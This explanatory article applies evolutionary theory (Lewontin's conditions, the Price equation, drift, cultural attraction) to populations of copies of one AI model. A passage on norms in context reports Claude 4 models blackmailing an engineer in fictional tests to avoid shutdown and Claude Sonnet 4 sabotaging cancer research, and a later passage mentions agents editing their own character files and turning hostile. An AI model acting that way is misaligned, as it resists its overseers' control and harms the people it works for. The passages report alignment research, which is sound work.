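# Evolutionary dynamics among populations of copies of one AI model

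## What is a population of copies, and what would it take for one to evolve?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and can carry out tasks on a computer by writing code and issuing commands. Its owner can run many copies of the same model at once, and companies now use such copies in teams of up to a thousand. Evolutionary theory was developed to explain populations of organisms that differ from one another, reproduce and pass on some of their differences. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to argue over whether it also applies to populations of AI systems. The question matters in practice because an evolving population can acquire traits that nobody designed or asked for. Copies of one model are an unusual case because they start out with so much in common.

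### One model, a thousand instances

A model consists mostly of its weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has billions of them. Given some text, the program combines it with the weights and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. After training, the weights are stored in a file, which ordinary use doesn't change. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that the file never changes once loaded and that every server loads the same one (reposted in Willison, 2024).

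An instance, or copy, is a single run of a model, with its own input and history but the same weights as other instances. People usually call an instance an agent when it has tools and works through a task in many steps. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) explains that each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access where it could edit files and run commands.

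An instance's behavior depends on its instructions as well as its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an instance receives before its task. It can be very short. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, began theirs with "You are an AI assistant for an arithmetic-answering service." The instructions for the Fermat team listed 60 statements to prove and described the tools. The designers also used them to create the team's only hierarchy, telling one agent, the lead, to split up the problem and hand out the parts, and the other 999, the helpers, to expect work from the lead. The lead and the helpers therefore behaved differently even though their weights were identical.

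Persistent memory means notes or files that outlast one conversation and that later instances read. The Fermat agents had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and a shared repository for the proof. The need for such files is clearer in a smaller project, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In that project, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Every session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files. A new instance could learn about its predecessors only from what they had left in the files. The "16 agents" were 16 places, each filled by a succession of short-lived instances. The size of a population of copies therefore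 depends on whether we count places or instances, and here the two totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

A developer creates a fine-tuned version of a model by training it further, usually on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. Instances of the fine-tuned version are copies of one another but not of the original; the two models are more like parent and child. Product names don't reliably show whether two models have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. A developer could also change a model's weights and keep its name.

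### Norms that come with the weights

A training-derived norm is a rule of conduct that all instances of a model tend to follow because training put it in their shared weights. For example, Anthropic trains Claude using a long document that sets out the values and behaviour it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes this document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

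All instances share a training-derived norm because they all load the same file. Suppose training has made a model inclined to report a failed test instead of hiding it. Then the lead and each of the 999 helpers have that inclination from the start, without having to learn it from one another or see honest reporting rewarded. Children, by contrast, usually pick up norms from the people around them, so neighbouring villages can hold different norms, and a norm can gain or lose followers one person at a time.

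All instances share this tendency, but their behaviour also depends on the input. An instance under pressure to finish, or one whose system prompt discourages the tendency, may act differently from the others.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin boiled Darwin's argument down to a few abstract requirements. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, holds that a population will change by natural selection while these conditions hold:

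1. Variation: individuals in the population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.
3. Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

The heredity condition is worded slightly too strongly, because it requires fitness itself to be inherited, and Lewontin later changed it. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a simple counterexample. Tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, but the advantage of height then disappears. The population has still become taller. It is enough for the trait to be heritable, meaning that individuals differ in it and their descendants tend to share the difference.

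Lewontin's conditions can be tried on software because they specify no mechanism of inheritance; cultural transmission would do as well as genes. "Any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve," he wrote, and his examples start with molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without that substance, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore had an advantage only in a particular environment, as would a system prompt that does well in one job and badly in another.

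Selection does not require a shortage of anything, either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population even though neither takes food from the other. Likewise, one way of instructing a model could become more common simply because people start more instances with it.

Godfrey-Smith also argues that variation does not have to be random and that the theory does not depend on the distinction between natural and artificial selection. It therefore covers the case of an engineer who copies the most successful prompt and deliberately improves it, though Godfrey-Smith allows that selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation was already aimed at it. Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents'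 generation.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that populations of language-model agents meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Part of the variation they rely on comes from differences between underlying models. A population of copies has only one underlying model, so its variation must come from prompts and whatever else can differ between instances.

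### Selection, drift and transmission bias

Fitness is the expected number of descendants an individual or variant leaves. Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants' traits lead them to leave more descendants than others. Two other processes can also change a population, and both are easy to mistake for selection.

Drift is change that occurs because some variants leave more descendants by chance. It can be large in small populations. Suppose four of ten agents have the instruction "double-check" in their system prompts, and the instruction has no effect. Ten new agents replace them, each taking its prompt from an old agent picked at random. The share of agents with the instruction will reach 0.6 or more about one time in six. With a thousand agents and the same starting share, a jump of that size would practically never happen.

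Transmission bias, or mutation bias, is a systematic change in a trait as it is copied. If a language model rewrites each prompt before passing it on and tends to drop short reminders, the instruction to "double-check" will become rarer even if agents that have it do just as well as the rest. A model that tends to add such reminders would spread the instruction even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues ran part of their experiment on evolving prompts without selection to isolate the effect of rewriting.

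### The Price equation

An equation named after the American population geneticist George Price, who published it in 1970, puts reproduction and biased copying into one sum:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in a parent. For a trait that is either present or absent, z is 1 for parents that have it and 0 for the others, and the mean z̄ is then the share that have it. Δz̄ is the mean among the descendants minus the mean among the parents. The number of descendants that a parent actually leaves is w, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Δz, without the bar, belongs to a single parent: it is the average trait value of that parent's descendants minus the parent's own value. E stands for the average over all parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z minus the product of their two averages. It is positive when parents with more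 of the trait leave more descendants. (Godfrey-Smith's version has no w̄, because he divides every w by the mean beforehand.)

The equation involves no biological assumptions. The new mean is the sum of all descendants' trait values divided by the number of descendants. Writing the average for each parent's descendants as the parent's value plus a change, then subtracting the old mean, gives the equation's two terms.

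Four of the ten agents in the earlier example carry "double-check". This time the instruction helps, because operators copy the prompts of agents that get their sums right. The numbers are invented, but Pilgrim and colleagues found "Double-check your calculations" among the prompts that evolved in a market that rewarded accuracy. The four carriers leave an average of 1.5 descendants each (two might leave two and two might leave one), and the other six leave an average of two thirds of a descendant each. Rewriting then removes the instruction from one of the carriers' six descendants.

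| Parents | Number | Descendants per parent | Descendants in all | With the instruction after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "double-check" | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Without it | 6 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 1 (mean) | 10 | 5 |

The mean number of descendants, w̄, is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The average of w times z is 4 × 1.5 / 10 = 0.6, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the covariance is 0.2. This is the change due to selection, which alone would raise the share from 0.4 to 0.6. Each carrier's descendants have the instruction five times in six, so Δz is −1/6 for a carrier and 0 for every other copy. The copying term is the average of w times Δz, which is 4 × 1.5 × (−1/6) / 10 = −0.1. The total change is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the share ends at 0.5.

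If rewriting had lost the instruction in one descendant out of three, the share would have stayed at 0.4, and an observer who looked only at the totals would have concluded that nothing was happening. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, the richer ones have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable, but a downward bias in inheritance gives the next generation exactly the same distribution of wealth. Lewontin's conditions can therefore all hold without the average changing.

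With the original loss of one in six, the instruction's share would climb towards 0.7 and stop there, provided carriers kept the same advantage and no copy gained the instruction through rewriting. At that point, selection raises the share to 0.84 in every generation and rewriting brings it back down to 0.7.

The equation does not separate selection from drift, because it uses the number of descendants each parent left, whatever the reason. If the four carriers had left six descendants by luck, the covariance would still have been 0.2. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed separating selection from drift by splitting each individual's number of descendants into an expected number and a deviation from it, with the deviations representing drift. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this works, since an expected value can itself come about by accident. On his account, natural selection acts on a trait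 only if differences in that trait partly caused the differences in reproduction. This seems the better test for prompts, because a prompt holds many instructions. "Double-check" might spread only because it was in the same prompt as useful advice about tools, in which case selection would be acting on the advice and not on "double-check".

### The trouble with exact copies

The example worked because the agents had different prompts. If the trait is instead fixed by the weights, as a training-derived norm would be, every instance has the same value of z. The covariance between w and z is then zero because z does not vary. An exact copy also has the same z as its parent, so Δz is zero. The Price equation therefore gives no change, even if one instance leaves a million descendants and another leaves none.

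Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that multiplies by copying its own weight file replicates but does not evolve. (He treats copying a model and then fine-tuning the copy as a separate mode of reproduction, which he did not test.) In organisms, he explains, most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to push mutation rates down. But drift and the resources that accurate copying requires keep those rates above zero, so evolution in living things never runs out of new variation. Nothing similar keeps the mutation rate of a computer file above zero. Exact copying is also the cheapest way to reproduce a model, far cheaper than training a new one, so the usual way of making more instances leaves no variation in their weights for selection to act on.

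If we consider only the weights, a population of exact copies lacks the variation that Lewontin's conditions for evolution require, however large it grows. Pilgrim and colleagues nevertheless report evolution in populations of twenty agents that all ran the same unchanging model and differed only in their system prompts. Whether the agents, the prompts or something else evolved depends on what one means by a unit of selection.

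## If the weights are identical, what can differ between copies?

According to Hintze, a language model could reproduce in five ways, one of which is copying the weight file. The other four all allow some variation, and he tried three of them. Most of his test models had between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherit | Where variation comes from | Outcome |
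|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Replication without evolution |
| It passes on a text from which each new model learns afresh | The text | Random errors in writing out the text | Selection improves what it acts on; the rest drifts |
| It copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Populations die out, stop mutating, or improve a little and stall |
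| It teaches a new model with its own output | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Random errors in the output | Nearly exact copies of the text, partial copies of the knowledge |
| It copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a collection of training documents | Changes to the documents | Untested |

Offspring that inherit a text also inherit the mistakes their parent made when writing it out. One of Hintze's models wrote "evs." for "ever" in a passage that had no function. The model that learned from this text passed the mistake on to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those passed it on to all 20 of its own.

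How such a text changes over many generations depends on which parts of it affect reproduction. Hintze followed several single lineages, each with something extra in its text. One carried a strategy for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. He let the best players reproduce, and within 107 steps the lineage improved from just under half of the trials correct to a perfect score. Another lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to reproduction. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of them (one now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?"), and the model could answer only 84 of the questions. Another lineage copied a short story but never used it, and the story lost its title and some of its words.

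Hintze describes the changes to the facts and the story as drift. He means that copying errors built up because selection did not remove them. He does not mean that one variant outnumbered another by luck, since each lineage consisted of one model at a time. Selection may have favored some of the changes to the story, though. It shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so copying it took fewer resources, which was an advantage in that lineage.

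The parent here was a real language model with 600 million weights. After two or three days of sampling and training, its child beat random guessing on standard tests by about a third as much as the parent did. Teaching also introduced a transmission bias, because the child kept more of the facts that the parent was surest of, whether or not they were useful.

Selection also acted on the accuracy of copying. In a population of 100 models that inherited a text, exact copies made up about 5.5% of the founder's offspring. Sixteen generations later the share was 92%, because accurate copiers left more working offspring. Hintze also studied models that inherited changed weights, running 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them, but twelve populations stopped mutating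 altogether. A mutation had switched off further mutation, and its carriers took over because none of their offspring were defective. When Hintze tried to prevent this by barring models identical to their parents from reproducing, all 80 populations in the experiment died out.

A company that runs many exact copies of a model starts where those twelve populations ended, so any variation among its copies has to come from outside the weights.

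### Which differences outlive an instance?

The same writing error can be a heritable mutation in one of Hintze's experiments but not in another. If offspring inherit the text, they inherit the error with it. If they inherit the weights instead, each writes its own text from those weights, so an error can ruin the parent's text without reappearing in theirs. A difference between two copies can therefore be inherited only if it gets into something that later copies load or read.

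Random sampling is the most basic source of difference, since it can separate even instances with the same input. A setting called temperature determines how far they are likely to diverge. The model gives every candidate word v a score z_v, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

Here τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate words w. Suppose that only two words have a real chance and that their scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the lower-scoring word has a probability of about 12%, so about 120 in a thousand instances would produce it. At a temperature of 0.5, about 18 would. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all instances produce the higher-scoring word. An early difference can grow because every later word depends on the words before it, but the difference is lost when the instance ends unless the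 instance leaves some trace of it.

A system prompt usually outlasts the instance that received it, so an operator can give the same prompt to a new instance. The new instance inherits whatever was distinctive about the prompt, which is why the prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market could evolve.

An instance's conversation history contains everything that users, tools and other agents have sent it, and its own replies. Instances that began alike diverge as their histories do. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) point out in *Same Method, Different Task* that a model with fixed weights reacts to what happens during a task, but the experience does not update the model. The history therefore normally disappears at the end of the session, much as an animal's memories disappear when it dies. Unlike with animals, however, an operator can save a history and start any number of new instances from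 it, all of which then "remember" the same events.

Persistent memory, such as the progress files in Carlini's compiler project, is designed to outlast the instance that writes it, so differences recorded there can be passed on. Descent is harder to trace through memory than through prompts, because many instances may write to the same file and a later reader can have hundreds of parents. A file that everyone on a team reads can make the team different from other teams, but it doesn't make the members different from one another.

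Tools are part of the set-up, so new instances get them whenever an operator reuses that set-up. Instances can also make tools. If an agent on the Fermat team saved a useful script in the shared repository, later agents could run it, but a script kept only in the agent's own sandbox would be lost when the sandbox was deleted.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so every copy of the new model inherits the change exactly. No other kind of difference is inherited as faithfully, but it doesn't distinguish those copies from one another. The same fine-tuning also doesn't always produce the same norms. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a statement of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier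 documents had discussed. Fine-tuning on another model's output can also transmit traits with no visible connection to that output, which is called subliminal learning.

### How differently do copies behave?

Differences in input affect selection only if they lead to differences in behaviour, and copies can behave very much alike. Downes and colleagues had 540 agents play a resource game, with 180 running on each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew on a common stock of materials over eight rounds, and each agent could request up to 36 units per round. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would take if the others took an average of 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 36 units.

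The researchers used these answers to sort the agents into types. Free riders would take the maximum whatever the others did. "Conditional withdrawers", which the researchers treat as the cooperative type, would take less as the others took more. In the version of the game where the agents read about payoffs that had no lasting effect on them, 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents were conditional withdrawers. No agent was a free rider in any version. Downes and colleagues compare this with a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, in which half the human participants were conditional cooperators and 30% were free riders.

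In another version, requests had lasting consequences because each agent had a reserve, lost 20 units from it every round and left the game permanently if it ran out. Llama agents in the first version had said they would take 30 units or more when others took little, but the survivors in this version said about 18. All of these survivors were still conditional withdrawers. A large shift shared by all copies, like this one, changes a population's average behaviour without creating differences for selection to act on. Claude agents hardly changed, and 13 of the 60 ran out of reserves because they requested too little. Only Nova agents became noticeably more varied. Their share of conditional withdrawers fell to 51%, while 27% took more when others took more and 22% fitted none of the types.

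The comparison with humans is looser than it looks from the percentages, as the researchers acknowledge. In Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment, each participant could contribute money to a shared pot but earned the most by keeping it. In the resource game, the program granted every request in full, and nothing an agent took could reduce another's reserve. The agents had nothing to free-ride on, so the absence of free riders is not very surprising.

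The uniformity could also come from mode collapse, the tendency of a model to keep producing its most typical kind of answer. All agents in a given version received the same prompt, and Downes and colleagues did not test whether varied backstories and preferences would have produced some free riders. They call mode collapse the most plausible rival to their own explanation, which is that language models have learned to predict text about social life without having anything at stake in it. They reply that a collapsed model might have settled on any behavior, whereas the agents settled on cooperation. This reply seems weak, because if the training text approves of cooperation, as they suppose, then cooperating is presumably the model's most typical answer.

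The identical prompts make the study a weaker comparison with people but a useful measurement of copies. Within each version, agents running the same model could differ only because of random sampling and what had happened in their own group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and version, at least 92% of the classified agents fell into a single type. Behavior varied more than this classification shows. In the version with lasting consequences, the stock left at the end averaged 57 units in Llama's groups, and the standard deviation across groups was 27.

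Other experiments had similar results. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had nine models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, 2026). In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models reproduced the overall course of cooperation in human groups but not the differences between individuals. A review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), cites a market experiment in which language models were also less varied than people.

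Different prompts should widen the range of behaviour, and sometimes they clearly do, as with the lead and the helpers on the Fermat team. But a thousand distinct prompts might produce far fewer than a thousand distinct ways of behaving. Downes and colleagues cite work in which agents with different personas converged towards an average persona.

### One norm in different contexts

Whether a norm learned in training affects an instance's behaviour depends on the situation. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In the tests, the model had tools and acted on its own, and the researchers think it fell back on expectations from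 its earlier training on general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

Changing the AI's name was enough to change a model's behaviour. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, though the rate was still high under the name Claude. In a separate experiment, models that had been given documents about Claude's constitution answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently.

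The effect of the name was found in one older model in an artificial scenario, but it shows how a difference in behaviour can be heritable without coming from the weights. If an operator gives the model a new name in the system prompt and other operators copy that prompt, every instance that starts from it could be less inclined to follow the norm, even though the norm in the weights has not changed.

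How widely a norm generalizes depends on how the developer taught it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset in which the AI advised users about dilemmas they faced worked as well as the best test-like dataset with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it did better in a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So even if a thousand copies all follow a norm in one setting, that is weak evidence about what they would do in another.

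Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training, writing that it often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues recommend the methods that generalized best among those they compared, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. Lindsey also notes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on identifying which features of the context drove the model's decision.

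### Weights as genome, or prompt as genome?

*Model Medicine* (2026) compares a model's weights to an organism's genes, and the system prompt and the rest of the deployment to its environment. Behaviour results from the interaction of the two. Cloned water fleas, for example, can grow protective helmets or not, depending on whether the water contains chemical traces of predators. Similarly, copies of one model may follow a norm in a chat and break it when they have tools.

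The analogy works less well as an account of evolution, though. Genes matter to natural selection because they vary and are inherited. Copies of one model inherit prompts that vary, but their weights are all the same. By that standard, the prompt is the genome, and the weights are part of the environment that every prompt shares. Hintze also had to change what he called the genome. It was the text when his models passed on a text, and the weights when they passed on their weights. In the second case, he treated the text as a product of the weights.

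Selection acts on differences between individuals. Copies of one model share the same weights, so the weights cannot explain why one copy leaves more descendants than another. This is why the prompt can be called the genome, even though it is only a few lines of instructions and would do nothing without the model's billions of weights.

A better objection to treating the weights as part of the environment is that each new instance inherits an exact copy of them. In this respect they resemble genes that no longer vary within a species but are still inherited. The weights can also influence how prompts vary, which an ordinary environment seldom does. If the model rewrites a prompt before passing it on, its weights help determine which changes occur, a little like the enzymes that copy DNA and make characteristic mistakes.

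Copies can inherit differences through memory files, saved histories and tools as well as prompts. Not all of an instance's input is inherited, though, because it includes the current task, which may never recur. The parts that operators or instances copy to later instances act like a genome, and the rest acts like an environment. When there are several models, or several fine-tuned versions of one, the weights vary too and the original analogy largely holds again.

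Biologists can test whether two populations of a plant differ by inheritance, or only because of where they grow, by raising seeds from both in the same garden. A similar test for copies would give the same task to instances with different prompts, memories and tools, then swap those items one at a time to see which behaviours transfer with each one. Repeating the swaps on a second model would show how much of the effect depended on the weights.

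## How do norms and traits pass from one copy to another?

A behaviour can spread through a population of copies when someone copies a prompt or file, when instances talk to one another, or when a developer trains one model on another's output. These channels differ in how accurately they transmit the behaviour and in who can pass it to whom.

### Copying prompts and files

A computer copies a system prompt or a memory file exactly, so a thousand instances can receive the same instruction. The instruction can spread both vertically and horizontally. Biologists call it vertical transmission when animals inherit genes from their parents. Horizontal transmission, between individuals that are not parent and offspring, is common in bacteria but rare in animals. An operator can transmit a prompt vertically by giving it to the next instance in the same job, or horizontally by pasting it into the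 set-up of an unrelated team.

Fidelity drops when a model rewrites the text, for example when an agent condenses its notes for a successor. An agent can also deliberately change what its successors inherit. Many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. According to research reviewed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the agents' behaviour depends mostly on this file and much less on how other agents react to them. Some agents are allowed to edit the file, and in documented cases their personalities drifted or they became hostile. An agent that edits its own file passes on a change it acquired during its lifetime, which animals cannot do by altering their genes.

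### Agreeing on a name

Instances can also influence one another without sharing a file. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a "naming game". In the standard version, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 copies of one model at random and asked each to choose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both players gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention the other 22 copies.

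The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only one model in each population. Populations of every model eventually agreed on a single letter. Three of the models reached agreement within 15 population-wide rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

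When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the winner was always A, which single agents already preferred. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no history chose the two about equally often, yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The researchers call this a collective bias, because it appears in groups of agents that show no bias individually. The evidence for Claude is weak, since 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in twelve.

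The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents responded to their histories. After one game, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched (99.4% of the time) and switched if it had not (97.3%). This rule cannot produce agreement by itself, because two mismatched agents that both switch just swap letters. The bias appeared in the third game, when agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, so agents met it more often, and their successes with it led them to keep using it. Testing a fresh instance would not reveal this bias, because a fresh instance has no history.

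To test how firmly a population holds to its convention, the researchers started with populations that had agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that converted the rest of the population.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
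| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M without any outside pressure. Llama 2 agents switched only when the "minority" pressing for change made up two thirds of the population. In a comparable experiment with people, a minority of about 25% was enough. The figures for Llama 3 are not strictly comparable with the others, because its agents remembered only three games and were tested under a different time limit.

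### Is it only recall?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the experiment. First, its code cut an agent's list of words down to the last one that had matched, so it was trivial that the agent would use that word again. Second, so much has been published about coordination games that a model may recognise the set-up from its training data and reproduce the published result. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did.

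In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the rule for cutting down the list is a standard part of the naming game, and that it treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q. On recall, they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A player who believes this and sticks to the first letter that works will hinder wider agreement, because other pairs will have settled on other letters. A model that was acting out a known ending also would not let a committed minority overturn it.

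The reply works well against the objection that models remember how the game ends, but less well against a weaker version, that models learned from human writing how people coordinate and are applying the lesson. Copying recent partners' choices is also a familiar strategy, and it would explain why minorities succeed. But this hardly matters for the question of transmission. The disposition to coordinate may well come from training, as a child's disposition to learn a language presumably comes from its genes. But no training text specified that a particular population should use M, so an agent could only learn from its partners which letter was in use.

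Results from larger populations make it harder to treat these conventions as culture. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on 11 pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate far larger groups of agents. In small groups, chance often decided which word won. As the groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that settled on "African" rose with group size from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

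Interaction could even reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also varied by model. Given "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his".

So the convention depends on chance in a small population and on the model's own dispositions in a large one. Two large populations of the same model will therefore usually hold the same convention, even without any contact. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that such a regularity is not a norm, because repeated runs under the same conditions can no longer end differently. It also points out that the game rewards agents for matching, and that researchers have known since the 1990s that such rewards produce conventions. Whether the regularity counts as a norm depends on the definition, but either way, an observer who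 finds the same habit in every team of copies cannot infer that the habit spread between teams.

### Retelling, and the dispute over cultural attraction

In the naming game, an agent either adopts a letter or doesn't. Most messages are longer, and recipients pass on their own versions of them. Students of human culture disagree about how much these changes matter. Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that culture consists of "memes", units that spread from mind to mind much as genes spread through bodies. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a more careful theory that does not need such units but still gives a central role to selection, in which people copy some individuals and practices more than others and the favoured practices spread.

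The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy what they see or hear. They reconstruct it using what they already know, and they tend to err in the same directions. Suppose each person in a chain glances at the previous person's drawing and reproduces it from memory. A meaningless scribble will change at every step, but a five-pointed star will survive, because each person recognises a star and draws one without copying the lines. Sperber, Nicolas Claidière, Olivier Morin and others developed this idea into cultural attraction theory. An attractor is a form that these reconstructions tend towards, wherever the chain began.

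The Price equation divides cultural change into a covariance term (selection) and a copying term (transmission bias). Accounts based on replication or selection predict that most change comes from selection, while cultural attraction theory predicts that most comes from transmission bias. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) reports experimental evidence for both processes, with the balance depending on what people are passing on.

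Language models made it easy to run very long chains. In an early study, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) passed a story along a chain of 50 agents. The story changed in bursts and hardly changed in between. The versions from the 14th to the 41st agent were closely similar, which may indicate an attractor. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" soon disappeared. These results came from a single chain, and the researchers called them preliminary.

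A larger study followed in the same year. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started chains from 20 human-written texts and ran each for 50 steps, repeating this five times for every combination of model and task. They told the agents to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

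final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the property. If s is 0, every chain ends up at the same value, whatever the starting text. If s is between 0 and 1, the attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s). Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 800 characters and s is 0.2, so the attractor is 1,000 characters. In one step, a text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 1,400, and one of 500 grows to 900.

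Attraction was stronger when the instructions gave the agents more freedom, and stronger for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) than for length. After many steps, the texts often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing a model on a single retelling would not have shown how the later texts would turn out.

### Why copies err in the same direction

Suppose that each instance rewrites a handover note for the next. One sentence in the note is a warning. An instance drops the warning 10% of the time if it is there and adds it 2% of the time if it is not. (These numbers are invented too.) If the current note has the warning with probability x, the next one has it with probability

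x′ = 0.9x + 0.02(1 − x)

This probability settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one in six, whatever the first note contained. Selection plays no part, because every note has exactly one descendant. If every second writer were a different model with the opposite tendencies, the probability would stay close to a half, because different learners can cancel out one another's distortions. Identical learners repeat the same distortion at every step, so a tendency too weak to notice in one rewriting can determine the outcome after fifty.

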